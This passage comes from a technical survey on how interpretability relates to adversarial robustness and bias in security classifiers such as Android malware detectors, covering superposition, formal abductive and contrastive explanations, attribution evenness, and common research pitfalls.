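| Weight on B | 20 | 0.67 |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages | 76° | 34° |
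| Shortest change that carries an average example to the boundary | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with no attack | 98.7% | 88.4% |

After adversarial training, the gradient points more directly from one class towards the other, roughly what a person would hope to see in an explanation. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this alignment is better for the robust classifier. The loss of accuracy in this example is not inevitable. They describe another arrangement of the data in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

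So robustness can make gradients more readable, but it is harder to say whether readable gradients make a model more robust. They do in the two-coordinate example, because the distance from a class average to the boundary is half the distance between the averages multiplied by the cosine of the angle in the table. The more closely the gradient aligns with the line between the averages, the farther an attacker has to move an average input to cross the boundary.

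Real networks weaken this connection because their gradients change from place to place. A network's gradient can be tidy at a photograph and change sharply just beyond it. Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though a successful attack exists nearby. Even a constant, fully readable gradient does not by itself protect a model. Drebin's gradient is its list of named weights, which is the same for every app, and two changes per app cut its detection rate to 60%.

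Input-gradient regularisation tries to improve both properties at once. During training, it adds a penalty for steep gradients to the usual loss L:

L(x, y) + λ × ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small change δ to the input raises the loss by about ∇ₓL · δ, which is at most the length of the gradient times the length of δ, so a smaller gradient limits the damage. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists this method, which it credits to Ross and Doshi-Velez, among several techniques that improve interpretability and also defend against attacks. But the penalty acts on the size of the gradient, not on whether a person can make sense of it. For a linear model, it is close to the penalty on large weights that made Lowd and Meek's spam filter harder to fool, and that filter was readable without the penalty. The method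 is therefore better evidence that models with small gradients resist small input changes than that readable models do.

It is also easier to get a readable picture by smoothing the explanation and leaving the network unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that impose human expectations on an explanation hide features the model still uses. Smoothing could therefore make a fragile network look more robust to a designer who judges robustness by such pictures.

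### More features than neurons

The other proposed cause is how a network stores what it has learned. From here on, "feature" can mean either an item in the network's input or something the network represents internally, such as fur or a wheel.

The outputs of a layer of 20 neurons can be treated as a point in a 20-dimensional space. In the simplest picture of such a layer, each feature is a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Twenty directions can all be at right angles, so that changing one feature doesn't affect the measurements of the other 19. A twenty-first direction has to overlap with some of the others. Networks can still use overlapping directions because most features are absent from any given input, so overlapping ones seldom appear together. Representing more features than there are neurons in this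 way is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues, who set out the idea in 2022, suggested that it might explain adversarial examples. It would also explain why networks are hard to interpret, because the output of a neuron that serves several unrelated features doesn't show which of them is present.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

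reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much the two directions overlap, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. The sum is the interference.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. Raising the target feature by 0.1 raises its reading by 0.1. If 30 other features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds another 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the reading rises by 0.4. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features. Networks learn to ignore weak readings, such as those below 0.25. This works on ordinary inputs, where perhaps one overlapping feature is present at full strength and adds a false 0.1. It fails when an attacker changes all 30 at once, a combination that ordinary data would hardly ever contain.

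The attacker's gain depends on whether the limit applies to each feature or to the total length of the change. If it applies to the total length, the best attack in this example moves the reading by 0.1 × √(1 + 30 × 0.1²), or about 0.114, only slightly more than the 0.1 from changing the target alone. Interference is then a serious weakness only if the overlaps are larger or there are many more of them. With 1,000 overlapping features, the best attack moves the reading by about 0.33.

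### Tests of the superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. Such a model packs more features into its units when each feature appears more rarely, so they could control this packing, called superposition, through the data. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from always to a tenth of the time, and attacked each with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Paired features interfere only by making each other's values negative, and the model's last step sets negative values to zero.

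Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training new models on an even mixture of clean and attacked examples. These robust models represented fewer features than ordinary models trained on equally rare features. In a detailed comparison of one robust and one ordinary model, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary one. The robust models also withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their amount.

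Gorton and Lewis also studied a realistic network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of increasing size. They could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, because they had no method for setting the level of superposition in a real network. They couldn't measure it directly either, so they relied on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large learned set. The reliability of these tools is itself open to question. The autoencoders reproduced the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if features overlap less in those networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would have this effect, but that doesn't rule one out.

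In the same study, a multi-step attack on ResNet18 activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the final stage as clean images did, while a single-step attack activated only 2% more than clean images. The multi-step result fits the idea that an attacker exploits many overlaps at once, but it doesn't show that the extra features caused the misclassifications.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to showing what happens when the overlap disappears. In their synthetic task, each input contains several pieces of numerical evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after any change and identify genuine adversarial examples with certainty. When the network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, standard attacks found changes close to those the interference formula predicts, with a cosine similarity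 of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random changes. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network stopped overlapping the classes, and 1,000 attempts at each tested attack size produced no adversarial example, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

Their explanation also accounts for attacks that work on more than one network. When the classes had no particular pattern of appearing together, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of successful attacks on one network also fooled another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of successful attacks did. Ilyas and colleagues propose that these attacks work because different networks learn the same non-robust features. The two explanations are compatible,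 since in both the data determine what the networks have in common.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a bottleneck at the last layer before classification. They then compared an attack's effect on each class with the effect expected if overlaps between classes governed the attack. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. The network with the narrowest bottleneck had an accuracy of only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the widest. In a replication on a different architecture, interference again grew as the bottleneck narrowed, but accuracy fell less. These correlations show that attacks follow the pattern of overlaps, but they do not measure how much of the network's fragility the overlaps cause.

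Stevinson and colleagues found the same effect in networks without a bottleneck when they increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The heavier penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Limiting the weights made the linear models harder to fool, but in a deep network the penalty may also crowd the features together.

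Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. It isn't necessary, because linear detectors such as Drebin are also vulnerable, even though they give each input feature its own weight and so have no superposition.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. Using the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, he made 30 of the 100 features robust by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of feature rarity he tried, whereas an ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes the model drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack.

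The result is neat partly because of how the experiment was set up. An attack can be about 10% as long as an average input, or roughly 1 at the values Elimadi used, while no non-robust feature can exceed 0.2. An attack could therefore be several times larger than any non-robust feature, so training strongly favoured dropping those features. The model also reconstructs its input rather than classifying it, and Elimadi describes the division into robust and non-robust features as an approximation. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but not that they do in a working classifier.

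### Robust networks with more features

Bereska and colleagues tested several kinds of image network and found that adversarial training often increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should reduce it in every network.

They counted features by how evenly a network spreads its activity over them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer, took pᵢ as the share of the total activity that belongs to feature i, and calculated

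F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is the number of effective features. Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one takes 70% and the others 10% each, F falls to about 2.6, because the less active features count for less. The measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it could without overlap. In toy models where Bereska and colleagues could calculate superposition directly from the weights, the autoencoder estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the direct values.

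They then trained networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, using attacks of increasing strength. The effect of this adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. With an easy task and a large network, a regime they call abundance, the number increased, up to doubling in two-class tasks. With a hard task or a small network, which they call scarcity, it fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Both effects occurred in ResNet-18, where early layers lost up to half of their features while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. The increase disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width.

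This seems to contradict what Gorton and Lewis found in the same architecture. But their networks were trained on ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so they may have been in the scarcity regime. The studies also measured superposition differently, one by how well an autoencoder could reproduce a layer and the other by how evenly the features shared its activity. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder and suit only comparisons. They also report patterns they can't explain, such as networks in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

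Even so, the number of features is probably the wrong thing to look at. Stevinson and colleagues point out that two networks can compress their classes equally and still have completely different weaknesses, because an attacker exploits particular overlaps. A wide network could add features that help it resist attacks without letting them overlap with the directions that determine its output. It would become more robust, but perhaps no easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues did not measure whether networks that gain features become more interpretable.

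### Are single neurons readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the assumption that superposition makes networks unreadable, a view he had helped to establish. The best-known example for that view is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Earlier researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer. He attributes this to the architecture and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

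Cammarata reports similar results for language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds a single main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

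Several other papers from 2026 support the same view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote as a companion to his essay, found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output rather than at everything that activates it. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or less of their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

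Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also doubts that researchers can be sure they have a complete picture, since harmless-looking neurons might do something unexpected in combination. The second objection matters more for a security classifier, because an analyst who can name every neuron still has to work out which combination triggered the alarm.

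If these findings hold, they weaken the case for superposition as the source of opacity, but they do much less to rule it out as a source of fragility. The 1% rate was measured on ordinary text, whereas an attacker searches for inputs on which features collide. Features can also overlap outside the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet-18 computes scores for its 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using 4,096 numbers. When there are more directions than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. A network could therefore have readable neurons and still be open to attack through the layer that turns their output into a prediction. Comparing the old and improved versions of InceptionV1 under attack would be a good test, because they differ in readability but not in size or training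 data.

### From photographs to malware

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and toy data, and the recent work on neurons comes mostly from language models. The conclusions are therefore only hypotheses about security classifiers, and some apply to them better than others.

The account of non-robust features links a network's fragility to its opacity because people can't see the pixel patterns the network uses. But many security features are named properties, which can be fragile without being obscure. The simulated attack on Drebin added features that were rare in malware and made Drebin more likely to classify an app as benign. These features are non-robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because they predict the label and an attacker can reverse their effect by adding them, yet an analyst can look up each one in the app's manifest or code. The account fits networks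 such as MalConv better, because they read a file's raw bytes, and a predictive byte sequence may mean no more to an analyst than a faint texture in an image does.

Superposition depends on how many features a network must represent, how rarely they appear and how many neurons it has. Mimicus+ has 135 input features and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, so it has enough neurons to represent each input separately, although it may build many more features by combining them. A network that took Drebin's 545,000 features as input would be under far more pressure to overlap them. Each app has only a small fraction of those features, so the data are sparse enough for superposition to be useful.

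The attacks also differ in how much they change each feature. In the interference example, the attacker changed 30 features by 0.1 each. Adding or removing a permission in an Android app changes that feature by its full value of 1. Thirty additions that each overlap the target by 0.1 would move the target's reading by 3.0, provided the app still ran.

A detector usually has only two output classes, malicious and benign, so their directions don't need to crowd each other. Two-class tasks were also the ones in which Bereska and colleagues saw adversarial training add features. If that carries over, adversarial training would make a large malware network harder to fool without making it any less crowded. Researchers could test this by training detectors of several widths on Drebin's features, with and without adversarial training, and measuring the number of effective features and the number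 of changes an attacker needs.

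## What an explanation reveals about robustness

An explanation might show how hard a model is to fool, even if it does not make the model harder to fool. Briguglio and Saad write that an interpretation can show a model to be robust. Logic-based explanations, which replace scores with sets of features that provably fix or change the verdict, have an exact connection to robustness, but they are slow to compute for large models. Melis and colleagues therefore tested a sign of robustness that is faster to compute, which is how evenly a model spreads its attributions across features.

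### Explanations that come with a guarantee

A hypothetical Android detector records three yes-or-no features of an app: whether it can send text messages (feature 1), whether it contacts a suspicious address (feature 2) and whether it hides part of its code (feature 3). The detector flags an app that has feature 1 and at least one of the other two, a rule written x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). It therefore flags an app with all three features, whose input is (1, 1, 1).

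An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the verdict, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. For this app, {1, 2} is an abductive explanation because the detector flags any app with features 1 and 2, whether or not it hides code. The set {1, 3} is also an abductive explanation, by the same reasoning.

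A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the verdict while all the others stay the same. Here {1} is one, because the detector never flags an app that cannot send text messages. The other is {2, 3}, and removing only one of those two features would not change the verdict.

These definitions let the free features take any value, whereas an adversarial example involves only a small change. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore restricted both to inputs within a distance e of the original. If v is the original input and κ(x) is the verdict on an input x, a set X guarantees the verdict when

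κ(x) = κ(v) for every x within distance e of v that agrees with v on all of X

and a set Y can alter the verdict when

κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for some x within distance e of v that agrees with v on everything outside Y.

The distance can be the number of features that differ, which suits yes-or-no features, or the largest change to any single feature, which suits pixels.

An adversarial example therefore exists within distance e exactly when a contrastive explanation does. Changing the features in which an adversarial example differs from the original can alter the verdict, so removing the unnecessary features from that set one by one eventually leaves a contrastive explanation. Conversely, a contrastive explanation requires some input within distance e that gets a different verdict, and that input is an adversarial example.

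Abductive and contrastive explanations also determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each of them and no feature can be removed without losing this property. Every contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. If some features are fixed but every feature of a contrastive explanation is left free, changing the free features could alter the verdict, so the fixed features don't guarantee it. An abductive explanation must therefore share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and because it is minimal, it contains only the features needed to do so. The same reasoning works in reverse. In the example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} each share a feature with both {1} and {2, 3}. The result builds on Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

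Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) point out in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that if no adversarial example exists within distance e of an input, the prediction has no contrastive explanations and its only abductive explanation is the empty set. No feature has to stay fixed to preserve the prediction, because no change within that distance can alter it.

### Explanations of the same size

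Suppose another detector flags any app with at least two of the three features. The table compares the two rules on the same app, with no limit on how many features an attacker can change.

| | Feature 1 and (2 or 3) | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Contrastive explanations | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Changes needed to flip the verdict | 1 | 2 |

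Every abductive explanation in the table contains two features, so an analyst who sees only {1, 2} can't tell whether an attacker has to change one feature or two. The analyst needs the full set of explanations. Feature 1 belongs to every explanation of the rule that requires it, so an attacker only has to change that feature. No single feature belongs to all three explanations of the any-two rule, so an attacker has to change two.

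The two rules' explanations also differ if the attacker can change only one feature. The any-two rule then has no contrastive explanation, and its abductive explanation is empty. For the other rule, {1} is both the only contrastive explanation and the only abductive one.

The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the least number of features an attacker must change to fool the detector. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that some set of k features can alter the verdict exactly when an adversarial example with k changed features exists. An analyst who sees only the contrastive explanation {2, 3} might conclude that an attacker needs two changes, when removing feature 1 would be enough.

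A longer explanation can mean a more fragile verdict. The three-feature phishing filter blocked a message with two misleading links, a new domain and an unknown sender. The only abductive explanation contains all three features, because all three must stay fixed to guarantee the verdict. Removing one link, using an older domain or writing from a known address would each get the message through. A verdict is robust when there is more evidence for it than it needs. The any-two rule has one feature to spare for an app with all three but none for an app with only two, and a detector can use many features without having any to spare.

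For numeric features, a contrastive explanation lists which ones an attacker would have to change but not which new values would work. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) supply such values in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. They set the changed features to particular values, identify which of the other features must stay as they were, and prove that the verdict then changes whatever values the rest take. In their tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally changed no more features than popular methods that find a single altered input.

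### What exact explanations cost

To find an abductive explanation, Huang and Marques-Silva start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time. After each step, they run a robustness tool, which searches for an adversarial example that changes only the free features. If it finds one, they fix the latest feature again. For the rule "feature 1 and (2 or 3)", freeing feature 1 allows an adversarial example, so they fix it again. Freeing feature 2 doesn't, so it stays free. Freeing feature 3 as well would let an attacker remove both 2 and 3, so they fix feature 3 again, and the explanation is {1, 3}. Starting with feature 3 would have produced {1, 2}.

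Computing an exact explanation takes one query per feature, and each query tests whether the verdict can change while certain features are held fixed. The result identifies the features that, when fixed, keep the verdict from changing. A designer who only wants to know whether an attacker can flip a verdict needs just one query, with no features fixed, so computing an exact explanation is not a faster way to measure robustness.

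How hard the queries are depends on the model. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), deciding whether any input gets a given verdict is easy for a decision tree but NP-complete for random forests and neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact explanations are useful even for trees, because the path to a verdict can test features that the verdict doesn't need. In a tree for judging positions in noughts and crosses, the path for one input tests five features, but two of them are enough to guarantee the verdict.

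For a linear detector with binary features, one can find the smallest contrastive explanation by sorting the possible changes from the largest drop in score to the smallest, then applying them in that order until the verdict flips. This works even for a model as large as Drebin.

Neural networks are much harder to explain exactly. Earlier exact methods could handle only a few tens of neurons. Huang and Marques-Silva reached 300 by limiting the distance from the original input, but in aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five input features. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) found that a standard explanation took about 45 minutes per handwritten digit on a three-layer network, and more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 picture on a seven-layer network with 230,000 non-linear units.

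Most of that time achieved little, because the tool ran out of time on the difficult queries and the standard method counts every unresolved pixel as part of the explanation. On the larger network, explanations of digits contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, too many to mean much to a person. De Palma and colleagues list unresolved pixels separately and leave them free in later queries, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the network's classification. This cut the time per CIFAR-10 picture to under two hours, and the method found 467 pixels where such a change existed, compared with none before.

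*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by giving up exactness. It calculates an upper limit on how far each feature could push the network towards another class, and can then free a whole batch of features at once if their combined limits are too small to change the verdict. Testing features individually would not justify this, because two features can each be irrelevant alone and decisive together. Under the any-two rule, for example, the verdict stays the same if any one feature is lost, but not if two are. The resulting explanation still guarantees the verdict but may contain features it doesn't need. Boumazouza and colleagues used the method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a network too large for exact methods.

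Contrastive explanations also take a lot of computation. On their largest digit network, Izza and Marques-Silva needed about 16 minutes per explanation with 30 processes running in parallel, while a simpler search did not finish within four hours. The explanations averaged 572 pixels, but this does not mean the network was robust, because the attacker could change each pixel only slightly. When an attacker can make small changes to many features, the distance they must move the input is a better measure of robustness than the number of features they must change.

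Finding every explanation is harder still because there can be so many. A detector that flags an app with at least 10 of 20 features has 184,756 abductive explanations for an app that has all 20, one for each way of choosing 10. The duality helps because, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes, computing contrastive explanations and then finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest abductive explanation. The hitting-set problem is also hard in general, but modern solvers can solve it in practice.

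### Evenness as a cheaper sign

Feature attributions take much less time to compute, and they can sometimes be a hint of the same information. The Shapley value divides the verdict on (1, 1, 1) among the three features, using an app with none of them as the baseline. Under the rule "feature 1 and (2 or 3)", feature 1 receives two thirds and the others one sixth each. Under the any-two rule, each receives one third. The attributions are uneven for the first rule, which an attacker can evade by removing only feature 1.

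The hint depends on the attribution method. Izza and Marques-Silva also score a feature by the share of contrastive explanations that contain it. By that method, each feature scores one half under the rule that requires feature 1 and two thirds under the any-two rule. The scores are equal across features under both rules, although the rules differ in robustness.

Melis and colleagues tested whether even attributions go with robustness in Android malware detectors. They used two measures of evenness. For an app with m attributions, let r₍₁₎ be the largest in absolute value, r₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest:

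F(k) = (|r₍₁₎| + … + |r₍k₎|) / (|r₍₁₎| + … + |r₍m₎|)

The measures are then

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × [m − (F(1) + … + F(m))]

E₂ = (|r₍₁₎| + … + |r₍m₎|) / (m × |r₍₁₎|)

E₁ falls when a few features dominate, because F(k) then gets close to 1 early. E₂ compares the average attribution with the largest. With four features and attributions that add up to 8, they work out as follows:

| Attributions | F(1), F(2), F(3), F(4) | E₁ | E₂ |
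|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

To measure robustness, Melis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the detector and can add up to a given number of features to an app. They calculated e^(−ℓ) for attacks of different sizes and averaged the results, where ℓ is the detector's loss on the altered malware. The loss grows as the malware looks more harmless to the detector. If an app's loss is 0 after a small attack, 0.5 after a medium one and 2 after a large one, the values are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and its robustness is about 0.58.

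They ran the study on two collections of apps. The older one, which Demontis and colleagues had also used, contains about 127,000 apps from 2010 to 2012. The newer one, called Tesseract, contains 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Its malware seems harder to recognise, since typically 4 to 10 antivirus scanners had flagged each sample, compared with 30 to 35 for the older malware. In each of five runs, the researchers trained the detectors on 60,000 randomly chosen apps.

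All five detectors used Drebin's features. They were Drebin's linear SVM, Sec-SVM, the nonlinear SVM, a logistic regression and a ridge regression (a linear model fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights). The table shows the correlation between an app's robustness and its E₁, calculated from integrated gradients.

| Detector | Older apps | Newer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
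| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |

For the nonlinear SVM, evenness correlates strongly with robustness and accounts for nearly four fifths of its variation. For ridge regression on the newer apps, evenness accounts for about 3% of the variation, and the correlation is only 0.10 with E₂. Melis and colleagues write that all the results for the newer apps were significant at the 0.01 level, but their table lists most of the ridge results only as p < 0.1.

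Gradient-times-input gave similar figures. For the four linear detectors, this agreement adds no evidence, because the two methods give identical attributions with a baseline of zero.

The plain gradient did much worse. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness doesn't vary and its correlation with robustness can't be computed. For the nonlinear SVM, the correlation between robustness and E₁ was 0.04 on the older apps and −0.78 on the newer ones, where apps with more even gradients tended to be easier to disguise. A designer who used the plain gradient to find the least robust verdicts on the newer apps would have picked many of the most robust ones.

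Melis and colleagues also compared average evenness with the share of malware that a detector still caught after 1 to 50 additions. Detectors with higher evenness generally caught more when evenness was computed with integrated gradients or gradient-times-input. They suggest that designers could use evenness to choose the most robust of several detectors without simulating attacks. Gradient-times-input needs one gradient per app, while a simulated attack can take thousands of steps.

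The comparison between detectors is weak evidence for this use because it covers only five, one of which was built to spread its weights. Comparisons between apps can also mislead. Sec-SVM had an E₁ of 73% for a malware sample that sends premium-rate text messages and 63% for one from the Plankton family. But the attacker needed 31 additions to disguise the first app and 39 to disguise the second, which had almost five times as many features, judging by the printed percentages. Both measures correct for the number of features, which partly determines how hard an app is to disguise.

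### Why evenness works against a few large changes

Spreading the weight over many features, as Sec-SVM does, reduces the harm from each feature an attacker adds to an app, but it can increase the harm when an attacker changes every feature slightly. For example, one detector might have weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another might have four weights of 0.5. Changing one feature by 1 can lower the first detector's score by 1 and the second's by only 0.5. Changing all four features by 0.1 can lower the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. Melis and colleagues therefore limit their claim to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features, and suggest looking for a different measure for continuous features.

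Even for added features, explanations are only indirectly connected to robustness. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and gradient-times-input score only the features an app already has, but the attacker adds features the app lacks. In each of the three invented detectors below, an app has four features and a score of 1, and the detector flags scores of 0 or more.

| Weights of the app's features | Weights of the features it lacks | E₁ | Additions needed |
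|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | many of −0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | one of −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | none below 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Two detectors with the same explanation differ fivefold in robustness, and the detector with the least even attributions can't be fooled by adding features to an app. A contrastive explanation would have shown these differences, because it can include features the app lacks.

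Evenness probably predicted robustness in the study partly because a training method that avoids large weights does so for both the features an app has and those it lacks. That doesn't explain why, for a single linear detector, evenness also predicted which apps were hardest to disguise. The most damaging features an attacker can add are nearly the same for every app, so an app's robustness depends mainly on its score before the attack. Evenness may largely have been a proxy for that score, which the detector already computes.

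The detector that additions can't fool is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers its score. *More Is Never Less* (2026) develops a monotone method for resisting additions. However, a monotone detector can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that an app is harmless, and an attacker who can remove or disguise a feature may still evade it.

The study did not test neural networks, attackers who lacked the detector's weights, or attackers who tried to manipulate the attributions themselves. Melis and colleagues note that a defender could ignore added code that never runs. An attacker would then have to change code that does run, without breaking the app.

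They also propose, but did not try, training detectors with a penalty for uneven attributions. A detector could satisfy this penalty by spreading its weight over features that an attacker can change together. In Sec-SVM's explanation of the text-message malware, five of the ten largest attributions belonged to components (ShowLink, Main, Notificator, Checker and OffertActivity) in one package, com.software.application. The measures count these as five separate pieces of evidence, but the malware's author could remove all five by renaming the package.

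## Where bias in security classifiers comes from

According to the opacity argument, opacity causes bias as well as fragility. But writers on security use "bias" for at least three different faults, and a model can have any one without the other two.

Sampling bias is a difference between the training data and the inputs a model receives in use. Suppose half of the apps in a training set are malicious, but only one in ten apps on people's phones is. A detector trained on this set may learn real signs of malware and still flag too many harmless apps, because training placed its decision boundary for a much higher share of malware. Sampling bias need not cause more mistakes for one group of users than for another.

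A model can learn a shortcut, a telltale sign unrelated to malice, even when its training data match the inputs it receives in use. For example, all the phishing mail a company receives for several months might come from one gang, whose software puts a double space in the subject line, while no legitimate message has one. A filter trained on the first month's mail could rely on the double space alone. Its training data would match the following months' mail, and it would make no errors for anyone until the gang changed its software.

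Uneven errors, meaning error rates that differ between groups, can occur even when a classifier uses real evidence and its training data covers the groups in the right proportions. For example, a bank's detector for stolen accounts might flag any login from a country that is new to the account. Thieves often log in from abroad, so the rule is relevant, but customers who travel every week will get more false alarms than customers who stay at home.

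In practice, sampling bias often creates the opportunity for a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only because of how people collected the data. Waterbirds really do appear mostly in front of water, so a model that classifies photographs of birds can use the background as a shortcut even if the photographs are a fair sample. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that correlation comes from sampling bias, and the model can use the signature as a shortcut.

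According to the same survey, models often use such correlations even when better evidence is available, because the shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. These reasons apply to readable and opaque models alike. Small models do have one advantage, because a model with far more parameters than it needs can memorise the few training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, so training does not push it towards the relevant features.

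### Ten pitfalls in published research

Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked how often faults of this kind get into published work in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). They skimmed ten years of papers from four leading security conferences and chose 30 that made prominent use of machine learning, on subjects from malware and network intrusion to online scams and game bots. Some of the papers were their own, including the one that introduced Drebin. Two of six reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. If they were still unsure, they gave the paper's authors the benefit of the doubt. Before these discussions, the reviewers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

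The reviewers looked for ten pitfalls. The table gives the share of papers in which they judged each one fully present. The figures come from a later version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024).

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
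| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns artefacts unrelated to security | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is little or no comparison with other methods | 20% |
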